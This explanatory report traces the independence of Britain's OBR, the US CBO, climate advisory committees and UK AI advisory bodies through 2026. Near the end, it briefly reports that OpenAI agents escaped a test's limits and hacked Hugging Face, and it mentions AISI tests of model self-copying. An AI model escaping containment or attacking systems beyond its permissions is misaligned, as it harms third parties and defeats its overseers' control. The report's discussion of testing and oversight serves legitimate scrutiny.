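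These rows show that independence has not made large, optimistic errors rare. They do not establish that the OBR is worse than the Treasury, because the error in a single forecast from a turbulent year will often be larger than a ten-year average error.

One cause is that the OBR, like most forecasters, wrongly expected for years that productivity, or output per hour of work, would recover after the financial crisis. It cut its productivity forecasts in 2017 and again in 2025. In its 2025 evaluation, quoted by the financial news service MNI, the OBR found that its forecasts had been somewhat too pessimistic about the near future and too optimistic about the medium term. Outside forecasters showed the same pattern and had no budget to defend, so political pressure is an unlikely explanation.

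Another cause of forecast errors is that governments change their plans. The OBR's March 2021 forecast put borrowing in 2022–23 at £106.9 billion, and the outcome was £128.4 billion, which was £21.5 billion higher. Later policy decisions, mainly help with energy bills after Russia invaded Ukraine, added £78.9 billion. Errors about the economy almost exactly cancelled out, because higher inflation raised both spending and tax revenue by about £88 billion. Other factors reduced borrowing by £57.4 billion. The overall error was therefore the net result of much larger errors that partly offset each other.

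The March 2024 forecast was almost exactly right on revenue but £64 billion too low on spending. The OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026) attributes the spending error to persistent inflation, high interest rates and the large increase in departmental budgets that a new government announced that autumn.

Some changes of plan are predictable. Governments often set tight spending totals for later years, which makes the forecast look healthier, and then raise them when they set departmental budgets. In 2023 the OBR called this a frequent source of error, and the October 2021 spending review alone had added £39.5 billion. Planned rises in fuel duty also improve the forecast, but ministers keep cancelling them. Before 2010 a Chancellor could improve the figures by influencing the forecast directly. Announcing restraint that may never happen still improves them, because the law requires the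 OBR to take government policy into account and bars it from modelling alternatives. The current Charter reduces this problem a little by letting the OBR judge whether departments will overspend their limits.

### Evidence from other countries

Britain has only one OBR, so researchers look for its effects by comparing countries with and without fiscal councils. The OECD cites studies that link these councils to smaller and less biased forecast errors. Britain's record fits the finding on size better than the finding on bias.

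The largest claim is that arrangements like Britain's lower the government's borrowing costs. Curtice and colleagues, writing for a parliamentary inquiry in 2026, estimate the saving at £37 billion to £55 billion a year. They started from three academic and IMF studies, which suggest that effective fiscal rules with an independent monitor lower a government's interest rate by 1.2 to 1.8 percentage points on average, and multiplied that reduction by Britain's entire government debt, roughly £3.1 trillion.

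The arithmetic is correct, but the result needs several qualifications. The underlying estimate is for the combined effect of fiscal rules and a fiscal council, so it doesn't isolate the council's contribution. *Minimal changes since the Budget*, a later Resolution Foundation summary, nevertheless credits the saving to "the existence of the OBR". Britain would still have fiscal rules without the OBR, though they would be easier for governments to get around.

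The calculation also treats all the debt as if it carried today's interest rate. If the government closed its forecaster, investors who already held fixed-rate bonds couldn't demand more interest. The government would pay higher rates only on new borrowing, including borrowing to replace old debt as it came due. In 2018 the average British government bond had more than 15 years to run, so the full cost would take a long time to build up. The saving is also very large compared with the government's entire interest bill, which was about £50 billion in 2018, although debt and interest rates have both risen since then.

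A deeper problem, as with the studies of forecast errors, is that cautious governments are more likely to create councils. Lenders would charge such governments lower interest rates even without a council. A study can adjust for past deficits, income and credit ratings, but it is hard to measure how seriously a country's politicians take debt.

Following one country over time does not remove the difficulty. Governments often create councils after a crisis, when deficits are unusually high and likely to fall with or without one. Britain founded the OBR when its deficit was at a post-war peak, and by 2017–18 the deficit had fallen to 1.9 percent of GDP. Economic recovery, tax rises and spending cuts explain most of that fall.

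The European Union is a somewhat better test because, since 2013, its law has required every country that uses the euro to have an independent body that monitors whether it follows its fiscal rules. Some governments that would never have volunteered now have one. But governments still decide how much money and staff to give these bodies, so the strong ones may again be in the countries that wanted them.

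A respected council plausibly makes borrowing somewhat cheaper, and the market turmoil after the 2022 mini-budget, which had no OBR forecast, also suggests this. The £37 billion to £55 billion figure is better treated as an upper estimate of the value of the rules and council combined than as the value of the OBR.

### Hungary's council after 2010

Hungary is an example of what can happen when a government inherits a fiscal council it does not want. Its parliament created a statutory Fiscal Council in 2008, after years of large deficits and misleading budgets. George Kopits, a former IMF official, chaired it, and a few dozen analysts produced forecasts and estimated the cost of bills.

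In the spring of 2010, as British politicians were preparing to set up the OBR, Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party won a two-thirds majority in the Hungarian parliament. Hungary's fiscal council criticised the new government's tax and budget plans that autumn, and by the end of the year parliament had removed its funding and its analysts. A council with the same name survived, made up of the governor of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair appointed by the country's president. The constitution adopted in 2011 gave it a veto over budgets that break the national debt rule. This made it one of the most powerful fiscal councils in the world on paper, but it no longer had the analysts who could have advised it on when to use the veto.

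Hungary also complicates the cross-country studies. The OECD's database of fiscal institutions still includes Hungary's council, so a researcher who recorded only whether a country had one would see no change in 2010.

The OBR's statute would not prevent something similar in Britain, since it leaves funding to the Treasury. The Chancellor needs the OBR's forecast to present a budget, and this protects the OBR better than the statute does. Hungary's finance ministry had kept making its own forecasts, so its government lost nothing it needed when the analysts left. A British government wanting to do the same would first have to take forecasting back into the Treasury, which the Charter requires to maintain its own economic expertise.

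## 2022–2026: Governments bypass the bodies or propose to weaken them

A British government can avoid the OBR's judgement by not asking for a forecast. Ministers did this when they announced their plans in September 2022. They left the OBR's staff, budget and powers unchanged, whereas Hungary had removed its analysts.

### September 2022: tax cuts without a forecast

Liz Truss became Prime Minister on 6 September 2022 and made Kwasi Kwarteng her Chancellor. According to Tax Journal's *Treasury Committee calls for OBR forecasts*, the OBR had begun preparing a forecast at the end of July and said it could deliver one by 21 September, though with less detail than usual. Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency minibudget* reports that the OBR had produced six short-notice forecasts in its first 12 years. The Treasury Committee asked Kwarteng to publish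 a forecast, but he did not take up the OBR's offer.

On 23 September he announced the Growth Plan, soon better known as the mini-budget. *OBR head makes case for rule change after disastrous mini-budget* (Dunton, 2022) reported that it contained £45 billion of unfunded tax cuts. According to the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR, 2024), the government also raised its planned sales of bonds, known as gilts, from £131.5 billion to £193.9 billion for the year. It was asking investors to lend an extra £62.4 billion without showing them an official estimate of the deficit.

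This was legal. The 2011 Act required two forecasts each financial year but did not require them to accompany the biggest decisions. The Charter required a forecast for a budget, but Kwarteng had avoided calling his plan a budget. In HM Treasury's *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast* (2022), a letter to the Treasury Committee, he correctly wrote that one forecast on 31 October and another in the spring would meet the legal requirement.

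Investors reacted within days. The interest rate on 30-year gilts was 3.7 percent on 23 September and passed 5 percent on 28 September, according to Central Banking's *BoE becomes reluctant market-maker of last resort*. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value. Many pension funds had in effect borrowed to increase their exposure to gilts, so as prices fell they had to sell gilts quickly to raise cash, which pushed prices down further.

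The Bank of England stopped this spiral with a temporary programme to buy up to £65 billion of bonds, as ICAEW's *How a blow-up in the gilt market sent shudders through the system* describes. The programme ended on 14 October, the day Truss dismissed Kwarteng. She announced her resignation six days later. The new Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, reversed most of the plan and published an OBR forecast alongside his own measures in November.

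Nobody can separate the missing forecast's effect on the turmoil from the effects of other causes. The Bank of England's *Financial stability buy/sell tools* treats weaknesses in the pension funds' investments as central to the crisis, and the Bank had also been about to start selling its own gilts. The tax cuts might have alarmed investors even with a forecast, which would have shown the borrowing they required. The BBC's *Risk of £50bn bond sale sparked emergency Bank of England move* reports that Jonathan Haskel, then one of the Bank's interest-rate setters, argued at the time that a "sidelined" OBR created more uncertainty, and he was probably right.

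The lasting financial damage may have been fairly small. NIESR's *The Truss/Kwarteng Mini Budget*, written a year later, notes that the extra interest investors demanded for risk had fallen to roughly its earlier level. The main tax cut that survived, the cancellation of a levy for health and social care, cost about £20 billion. The political damage was much greater, and it made later Chancellors wary of announcing a large package without the OBR.

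### The Budget Responsibility Act 2024

Two months after the mini-budget, Richard Hughes, then chair of the OBR, told MPs there was a strong case for requiring an up-to-date forecast with any major fiscal statement, except in an emergency. Labour took up the idea and passed the *Budget Responsibility Act 2024* within about ten weeks of winning power. Ministers call its main provision the "fiscal lock".

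Before a minister announces a "fiscally significant" measure to the House of Commons, the Treasury must ask the OBR for a forecast that takes the measure into account. If the Treasury fails to ask and the OBR considers the measure significant, the OBR must tell the Treasury Committee so and then prepare a report on the cost as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under HM Treasury's Charter, a measure is significant if it costs or saves at least 1 percent of GDP in any year of the forecast. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright put this at £30 billion in *Budget Responsibility Bill introduced into Parliament* (2024), and the sum rises as the economy grows. Costs and savings count separately, so a £35 billion tax cut qualifies even if a £35 billion spending cut pays for all of it. The tax cut would still qualify if it were split into four smaller announcements, because the OBR adds together everything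 that its last forecast left out.

The exemption for emergencies is narrow. A measure must respond to an emergency and be temporary, which the Charter defines as intended to end within two years. The Treasury has to explain why it considers the situation an emergency, and the OBR can report anyway if it reasonably disagrees. Under these rules, the planned two-year cap on household energy bills that Truss announced in September 2022 would probably have been exempt, but the permanent tax cuts would not have been.

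Ben Zaranko, an economist at the Institute for Fiscal Studies, called the lock a "rather theatrical" promise not to hold another mini-budget, according to Civil Service World's *New fiscal framework becomes law as MPs back Charter for Budget Responsibility*. He has a point, because the Act does not stop a Chancellor from holding one, and a report published weeks later would be too late to calm a five-day panic. The threshold is set in the Charter, so a government with a majority could also raise it, provided it published a draft 28 days beforehand.

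Still, the Act fixes the weakness that Kwarteng used. In 2022 the OBR was preparing a forecast but needed the Chancellor's request to complete and publish it. It would now have to report without a request.

### 2025: the Senate chooses another baseline

In 2025, Republicans in the US Senate could not stop the CBO from estimating the cost of their tax bill, but they could choose which estimate the Senate would use.

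Opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Reconciliation lets a simple majority pass certain budget bills, subject to extra limits. Under one of these limits, the Byrd rule, a senator can object to provisions that would increase deficits after the period the budget resolution covers, which in this case ended in 2034. Setting that objection aside takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats.

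Most of the income tax cuts that Congress passed in 2017 were due to expire at the end of 2025, and Republicans wanted to make them permanent. Measured against current law, this would add to the deficit indefinitely and break the Byrd rule. Lindsey Graham, the Republican chair of the Senate Budget Committee, therefore used his authority over estimates to adopt a "current policy" baseline, which assumed the tax cuts would continue. In late June the CBO published estimates of the Senate bill against both baselines.

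| Baseline | Assumption about the expiring tax cuts | Effect of the bill on deficits, 2025–2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | They end on schedule | Increase of about $3.3 trillion |
| Current policy | They continue | Decrease of about $0.5 trillion |

The bill was the same in both cases. The difference of almost $3.8 trillion came from whether continuing the tax cuts counted as a new cost.

Democrats objected, and on 30 June the Senate voted 53 to 47 to accept Graham's approach. The bill passed the next day by 51 to 50, with the Vice President breaking the tie, and became law on 4 July. Formally, the Senate obeyed its procedural rule, because the Budget Act lets the budget committees determine the estimates the rule uses. The CBO later estimated that the final act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over the decade, plus about $0.7 trillion in interest.

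The Republicans had a reasonable argument for their baseline. A family whose tax rate stays the same does not feel it has received a tax cut. The CBO also normally assumes that some large spending programmes will continue past their legal expiry dates, which arguably treats spending more generously than taxes. But Congress had given the 2017 tax cuts an end date partly to keep their official cost within the limits at the time. Treating their renewal as free in 2025 meant that the cost of the later years was left out of both votes.

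No market panic followed, and the majority faced few immediate consequences. The next Senate majority, of either party, can cite the precedent to extend its own expiring programmes.

### The White House and the CBO

The administration also attacked the CBO. In May 2025 the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, accused the office of partisan bias, and President Trump described it as controlled by Democrats. The CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, had worked at the Treasury under George W. Bush, a Republican president.

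The more substantial complaint was that the CBO assumed too little economic growth and so underestimated future tax revenue. The office's five-year growth forecasts have tended to be slightly too high, so its record does not suggest a habitual bias toward low growth. It could still have underestimated how much this particular act will increase growth, but there will be little evidence either way for several years.

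Only Congress can remove the CBO's director. Republicans controlled Congress throughout 2025 and 2026, and their leaders could have replaced the director or shrunk the office to please the White House, but they left the office in place. In 2026 it was still estimating the cost of bills and answering inconvenient questions from Democrats. Lawmakers in both parties need early estimates to draft their own bills, which gives them a reason to keep the CBO even when they overrule it.

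The director's current term ends in January 2027, so the new Congress can decide early on whether to keep a nonpartisan economist in the job.

### October 2025: a pledge to repeal the Climate Change Act

The main threat to Britain's Climate Change Committee is the repeal of the Climate Change Act, the law that created it. On 2 October 2025 Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised that her party would repeal the Act if it returned to government, although the party had supported the original bill. Repeal would end the 2050 target, the carbon budgets and the government's duty to reply, and would leave the Committee without a legal basis.

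Badenoch accepted that climate change was real but argued that the Act had made energy more expensive without reducing global emissions. The Conservatives said the Act forced ministers to put emissions targets ahead of the cost of living, and promised an energy strategy focused on cheap and reliable supply. The High Court cases gave this argument some support, since campaigners had twice used the Act to make an elected government rewrite its plans.

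Theresa May, the Conservative Prime Minister who had legislated for net zero, called the pledge a "catastrophic mistake". Business groups such as the CBI also defended the Act, because companies planning a wind farm or factory want to know the rules many years ahead.

Repealing the Climate Change Act would reduce energy bills by less than supporters of repeal suggest. Most of the levies on electricity come from other laws, and the Committee has itself asked ministers to take policy costs off electricity bills. The Act already lets a government change the 2050 target if it obtains the Committee's advice, explains any departure from that advice and wins Parliament's approval. A government that only thought the target too expensive could use that procedure. The repeal promised by the Conservatives would also remove the government's duty to explain why it departs from independent advice.

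Reform UK, a right-wing party that led national opinion polls in the second half of 2025, goes further and wants to abandon net zero. In July 2025 its deputy leader, Richard Tice, warned wind and solar developers that a Reform government would try to cancel new subsidy contracts. But both parties had given up criticising the OBR by February 2026, according to Haigh (2026), in *The OBR is throttling Britain's economy*. They evidently object less to independent advisers in general than to the one whose advice conflicts with their energy policy.

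The Act was still in force in late 2026, and the next general election does not have to take place until 2029. But investors have to allow for the possibility that the law will not last, so the pledge may already be reducing the certainty the Act was supposed to provide.

### New Zealand narrows its commission's role

In October 2025, New Zealand's government announced that it would change its climate law and aim to cut methane from farming and waste by 14 to 24 percent by 2050. The country's Climate Change Commission had recommended 35 to 47 percent. Weeks later, ministers announced changes to the Commission.

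Proposed changes in New Zealand would weaken the Climate Change Commission's role in advising on emissions reduction plans and delay the government's duty to respond to its advice by two years, according to Averchenkova. They might also relax the requirement for the Commission to consult the public. New Zealand holds elections every three years, so a two-year delay could easily leave the response to the next government.

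The best argument for the changes is that ministers are responsible for the emissions plans and have their own officials to help write them. A second round of formal advice takes time and money, and a government that will reject it may see little point in asking for it. The argument against the changes is that officials work for the minister whose plan they are assessing. The Commission's separate advice also gives the opposition and the public something to compare the plan with.

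New Zealand's courts had upheld the Commission's advice in an earlier challenge, but they could not protect the Commission from a change in the law. New Zealand has a single-chamber parliament and no court that can strike down an act, so a government with a majority can quickly rewrite an adviser's statute. In August 2026 Averchenkova still described the likely effect on the Commission as a future one. Her favourable evidence of the Commission's influence dates from before March 2024, so it doesn't show how well the Commission can work in its narrower role.

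### November 2025: the OBR publishes too early

The OBR caused its next crisis itself. On 26 November 2025, people could open its forecast online about 45 minutes before the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, presented the budget to the Commons. The forecast detailed her tax and spending measures. The OBR blamed a badly configured website that lacked the protections needed to block early access.

The OBR's non-executive members investigated and reported on 1 December. They called it the "worst failure" in the office's history and found that someone had also gained early access to its March forecast, according to The Week's *How the Office for Budget Responsibility became a lightning rod for criticism*. Hughes resigned the same day. Less than five months earlier, he had indicated at his reappointment hearing that he would serve a full second five-year term, according to the Treasury Committee's *Reappointment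 of Richard Hughes as Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2025).

The investigators had not had time to examine older forecasts thoroughly. Treasury minister James Murray promised the Commons a deeper inquiry (Parallel Parliament, *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate*, 2025), and the National Cyber Security Centre completed it in February 2026.

The failure made the OBR somewhat less independent in practice. It published its March 2026 forecast through the Treasury because its own new system was not ready. The chair of the Treasury Committee stressed that the Treasury did not interfere with the contents. In June, the OBR's *Headline news* (2026) still described interim arrangements that used both the government's website and the OBR's own. An adviser's right to publish is less secure in practice if it depends on the publishing system of the ministry it assesses.

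The Treasury then took more than six months to nominate a new chair. The OBR continued with the other two members of its Budget Responsibility Committee, David Miles and Tom Josephs, who produced the March forecast. Reeves nominated Haskel, the economist who had warned about sidelining the OBR in 2022, in June 2026 (Civil Service World, *Imperial College professor nominated by Reeves as next OBR chair*, 2026). The Treasury Committee approved him in July.

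The Treasury Committee had moved quickly but was annoyed by the delay. It warned the Treasury that a future committee would be entitled to "ignore any Treasury request for speed". The Committee can veto a candidate for the job but cannot make the Treasury nominate one, and the law sets no deadline for a nomination.

### One test of the fiscal rules a year

In the same November budget, Reeves announced the move to testing the fiscal rules once a year. According to HM Treasury, the 2011 Act required an assessment with each forecast, so ministers had to amend the Act through a finance bill as well as change the Charter.

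The move to an annual test was meant to give a Chancellor less reason to make hasty policy changes because of a few months of bad data. In the spring of 2025, an OBR forecast had shown that Reeves was likely to miss her main rule by a small amount. She announced welfare cuts to close the gap, and later abandoned them. Although the move to an annual test came in the same week as the early release, it was not intended as a punishment.

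It also lets ministers postpone an embarrassing verdict until the autumn. But this weakens scrutiny only modestly, because anyone can compare the OBR's spring figures with the rules.

### The democratic objection

Reeves's welfare cuts gave critics of the OBR a good example of what they disliked about it. A revised estimate from an office of about 50 people seemed to have changed an elected government's policy on disability and sickness benefits. Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* complained that "unelected and barely accountable officials" were setting taxes and public services.

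Louise Haigh, a Labour MP and former transport secretary, argued in February 2026 that the five-year forecasts of the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) favour spending cuts, which save money at once, over programmes whose benefits take longer. Her example was Sure Start, a network of centres for young children and their parents that Labour began in 1999. Its costs appeared in the budget immediately, but many of its benefits came years later, when the children were healthier and did better at school. She wanted to keep the OBR, but with ten-year forecasts at every budget and rules that judged borrowing over the whole economic cycle.

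*A democratic fiscal framework*, a paper from the left-leaning New Economics Foundation think tank, would go further and replace the OBR with a new Office for Fiscal Transparency. It argues that the current system gives the OBR "an effective veto" over policy. Under the proposal, the Treasury would again produce the official forecast, and the government would have to meet its fiscal rules only on the Treasury's figures. The new office would publish its disagreements with the Treasury, and a separate committee would say which side it found more convincing on each disputed point.

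The claim that the OBR has a veto is the weakest part of this case. Robert Chote, the OBR's first chair, answered it in February in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). He said that only two of roughly 55 fiscal councils worldwide produce forecasts that bind the government, and the OBR is not one of them. Most of the councils recommend policies, which the OBR does not do. The Charter also gives the Chancellor a way to disagree with the OBR, although the foundation writes that there is none.

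Chancellors also write the fiscal rules and decide how much room to leave for bad news. Julian Jessop of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, told the Treasury Committee in March that a margin of a few billion pounds means little (*Oral evidence*, 2026). The government raises about £1.5 trillion a year and spends about the same. If revenue were 1 percent below forecast and spending 1 percent above, the deficit would be about £30 billion larger. A Chancellor who leaves a £10 billion margin therefore takes a considerable risk, and the OBR is not responsible for that choice.

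The critics have a stronger case when they say that forecasts contain value judgements. Lydia Prieg, the New Economics Foundation's chief economist, told the Committee that economists disagree about almost every important assumption, including how much public investment increases growth. Even choosing a figure from the middle of the published research is a judgement, and it favours established views. Ben Clift, a political economist at Warwick University, added that one or two people make many of the OBR's key economic assumptions, and gave its repeated overestimates of productivity as an example.

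Ruth Curtice suggested expanding the OBR's committee from three members to five, since similar bodies abroad have six on average. Prieg preferred as many as nine, who could disagree in public, as members of Germany's council of economic experts can. Either change would bring in more views without returning the forecast to the Treasury.

The foundation's proposal to return forecasting to the government would again tempt Chancellors to improve the figures. It would also leave the independent body only checking the government's forecast, and Chote warned that such bodies often struggle to get information.

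Haigh is right that a five-year forecast can miss the benefits of long-term spending, but she overstates the bias when she writes that the system gives credit only for spending cuts. The OBR also counts revenue from tax rises, and it sometimes counts the growth it expects from a policy. In March 2025, for example, it estimated that easier planning rules would raise GDP by 0.2 percent within five years.

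Miles and Josephs said a ten-year forecast horizon would make the OBR's report "less credible" and might not affect investors, according to City AM's *OBR chiefs warn jostling Labour MPs against fiscal rules change*. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the CBO, supported the idea. The CBO already publishes ten-year projections.

### What the MPs concluded

The Treasury Committee opened its inquiry on 12 December 2025, less than two weeks after Hughes resigned. It received 27 written submissions and held four public hearings. The committee announced its findings on 23 September in *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), which rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. The MPs thought many calls for reform came from a wish to spend more and were a poor substitute for making difficult decisions.

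The MPs accepted part of Haigh's argument and recommended an additional ten-year forecast. The government would still test its fiscal rules against the five-year forecast, so ministers could use the longer one to argue for an investment but not to relax a limit. The MPs also asked for a Commons debate on the OBR's report on long-term risks. Hughes had complained to them that the Treasury's replies to that report had shrunk to 10 to 20 pages.

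By then Andy Burnham had become Prime Minister with Haigh's support. He had said in 2025 that Britain had to stop being "in hock" to the bond markets, but in June 2026, shortly before taking office, he promised to keep the fiscal rules, as Professional Adviser's *Burnham fiscal rules pledge welcomed but 'jury is still out' on PM-in-waiting* (2026) reported. His Chancellor, John Healey, presented the October budget with an OBR forecast as usual. Burnham's faction had criticised the system from outside government, but its members apparently found it too risky to abandon once they were responsible for government borrowing.

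### What protected each body

The bond market has been the OBR's strongest protection, and it worked in 2022 when the statute did not. It acts quickly and can frighten a government of any party, but it is unreliable. It reacted against the mini-budget partly because of a weakness in pension funds that had nothing to do with the OBR. Parliament added protections later through the 2024 Act, the veto over the new chair and the Treasury Committee's public support. These make it harder to bypass the OBR quietly, but a government with a majority could still change the law.

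The CBO's statute kept its standard estimate public in 2025, so everyone could see the $3.3 trillion figure that the Senate had chosen to disregard. The procedural rule offered no further protection once a majority chose another baseline. The office survived the White House's attacks because Congress, which controls its director and funding, still found it useful.

The Climate Change Committee is not protected by a market that reacts within days, and ministers can act without its figures. The courts have enforced some of the government's duties under the Climate Change Act, but they cannot stop Parliament from repealing it. The survival of the Committee and its New Zealand counterpart depends mostly on whether enough politicians and voters want to keep them. Britain's cross-party agreement on the Act lasted about 17 years. A party that promised repeal and won a majority could repeal the Act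 with one bill.

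## 2018–2026: British advisers on AI without a statute

Parliament did not create any of the British government's advisory bodies on artificial intelligence, so ministers have been able to rename, move or close them without the parliamentary vote that repealing the Climate Change Act would require. Since 2018 governments have set up three: the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the AI Council, and what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). They absorbed the Centre into a department and closed the Council. AISI's legal position is no firmer than theirs was, although it is much larger and the Prime Minister read parts of its warning about advanced AI to MPs in November 2026, the day after he received it.

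### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

Philip Hammond, then Chancellor, announced the Centre in his November 2017 budget. It was to advise ministers on data and AI. Most of the worry at the time was about targeted advertising, biased decisions and personal data.

The government consulted on the Centre's design in June 2018 and published its response that November. The plan partly resembled the Climate Change Committee. The government intended to put the Centre on a statutory footing in due course, and undertook to consider its recommendations and respond to them publicly. But it wanted the Centre to start work before there was legislation, so the Centre opened inside the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, staffed by civil servants and with a board of outside experts under Roger Taylor.

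Starting an advisory body before legislating avoids waiting for a bill, which can take a year or more, and the trial run may show what the law should contain. It also removes the urgency to legislate, because once the body has an office and a list of publications, ministers can always find a more pressing use for parliamentary time.

Two of the Centre's reviews made substantial recommendations. In February 2020 it reported on online targeting, the systems that decide which posts, videos and adverts each person sees. It called for a regulator to oversee them, public archives of political and some other adverts, and a power to make platforms open their data to independent researchers. The government was already planning an online safety law, which Parliament passed in 2023. In 2025 a separate act created a power to give researchers access to platforms' data.

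In November 2020 the Centre reported on bias in algorithms used for recruitment, lending, policing and local government. It recommended requiring public bodies to disclose how they use algorithms in important decisions about people. A year later the government published a standard form for these disclosures but left its use voluntary. In February 2024 ministers announced that central departments would have to use the form as a matter of policy, not law. Departments added very little to the public register for most of that year.

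These results are respectable for a small advisory body, but they came slowly, and the promise of a public response does not seem to have sped them up. No law set a deadline for the response or required a minister to lay it before Parliament. Nobody was responsible for assessing what the government did afterwards, as the Climate Change Committee does for climate policy each June. Recommendations were most successful when a department already had a policy to attach them to.

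The Centre also published short papers on subjects such as deepfakes and smart speakers, two editions of an "AI Barometer" of risks and opportunities, and, in December 2021, a plan to develop a British industry that checks AI systems. In September 2020 the government was still asking the public, in a consultation on its data strategy, how statutory status would help the Centre do its work, but it never introduced a bill to grant that status.

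In February 2023 the Centre moved to the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). That September the government let the outside board lapse, and in February 2024 it renamed what remained the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, an ordinary part of the department. The Centre had no statute, so its supporters had nothing to vote on, whereas supporters of the Office of Technology Assessment could at least force votes in Congress.

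### The AI Council

In 2019 the government set up the AI Council, a looser, part-time committee of people from business, universities and public bodies. The entrepreneur Tabitha Goldstaub chaired it. Its main publication, the *AI Roadmap* of January 2021, made 16 recommendations on topics such as research, skills and public trust, and called for a national AI strategy.

The government published a national AI strategy that September. It responded much faster than it did to the Centre on algorithms, but most ministers welcome advice on how to grow a fashionable industry. The Council ended in 2023, by which time the government had shifted its attention and money to the risks of the most capable models.

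### From a taskforce to an institute

In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI, a common term for models like those behind ChatGPT. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, led it. At an international summit at Bletchley Park that November, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding paper, gave the institute three jobs: testing advanced models, doing research on safety, and sharing information with other governments, companies and the public. The paper argued that only governments can run national security tests, because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. To judge whether a chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon, for example, testers have to know which details are dangerous and which a student could find in a library.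 Sunak made a simpler argument, that "companies can't be left to mark their own homework," in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

In February 2025 the Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The risk of losing control of AI systems stayed within its remit. In *Letter AI Security Institute*, Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and promised to keep both Houses of Parliament updated on the institute's work. An act would normally fix an adviser's mandate and reporting dates, but here a minister changed the mandate by announcement and made the promise about reporting in a letter.

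Ministers can also choose AISI's leaders without asking a parliamentary committee, whereas the Treasury must ask one when it appoints the head of the OBR. Henry de Zoete, one of the institute's directors in 2026, previously advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

AISI's great advantage has been its funding. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, which is more than the entire staff of either the Climate Change Committee or the OBR. The October 2026 budget added £500 million for testing frontier AI, building cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). AISI will receive only part of that. A government that cares about a subject can fund an adviser this generously without a statute, but the funding can end just as easily if priorities change.

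The institute's place in Whitehall has also become less clear. By September 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, held posts in the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, according to the address on the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). In late November the institute's website still described it as part of DSIT. Governments often reorganise departments, and a unit inside one can be moved each time. The Climate Change Committee has outlived two departments responsible for climate policy, but its duties stayed the same because they were set out in an act.

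### Testing by invitation

AISI is best known for testing models before their release. A company gives the testers early access and learns of weaknesses in time to fix some of them, but it still decides whether and when to release the model. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published joint tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. The companies' participation showed that leading developers would cooperate without a law requiring it.

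*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute's early tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. It adds that the institute has brought skilled people into government on lower salaries than companies offer, and that 10 other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. The Star reported that in 2026 the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules somewhat similar to the British approach.

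The AI Security Institute publishes much of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts on chemistry and biology tasks. It also tracks the models' progress on simplified versions of two other abilities, speeding up AI research and copying themselves from one computer to another. Inspect, the institute's software for running such tests, is free for anyone to use, and in June 2026 the institute released more of its evaluation code.

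The AI Security Institute says it cannot disclose all its methods and research objectives because its work is sensitive. This is reasonable, since a full set of test questions would help a company train its model to pass and might also help a terrorist. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the withheld material is dangerous and how much would only embarrass a company or a minister.

The larger weakness is that AISI cannot require a company to hand over a model. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model. In the Commons, Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the report, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

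On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had tested them, according to a *Politico* report cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model because "they're American companies".

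The institute kept some access. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) describes the institute's evaluation of a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed by the end of November. Still, a decision in Washington had apparently forced British testers to wait, and their technical skill and good relations with the companies gave them little influence over it.

A British statute would solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require any company that sells an AI service in Britain to submit new models for testing first. But if the White House told a company to wait before submitting a model, the company would have to disobey one government or delay its British release. The OBR's right to information works well partly because the information is already inside the British government. One short bill could give AISI fixed terms for its leaders, a protected budget and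 a right to publish. Reliable access to American models would probably need American agreement as well.

### The promise of a statute

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Kyle said that a bill would turn the companies' voluntary commitments into law and make the institute an arm's-length body, which ministers would fund but not run from day to day. In January 2025, the government restated its intention to give the institute a statutory footing.

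No bill followed that year. Ministers were in a bitter dispute with musicians, writers and publishers over whether AI companies could train models on copyrighted work without permission, and any AI bill would have reopened it. Ministers also wanted American investment, and the new administration in Washington disliked foreign regulation of American technology companies.

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident. She asked whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements. She requested a reply by 18 September, but the deadline was not legally binding.

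Another committee chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Narayan on 16 September about AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In his short letter, he neither promised nor ruled out a statute, and he did not mention AISI.

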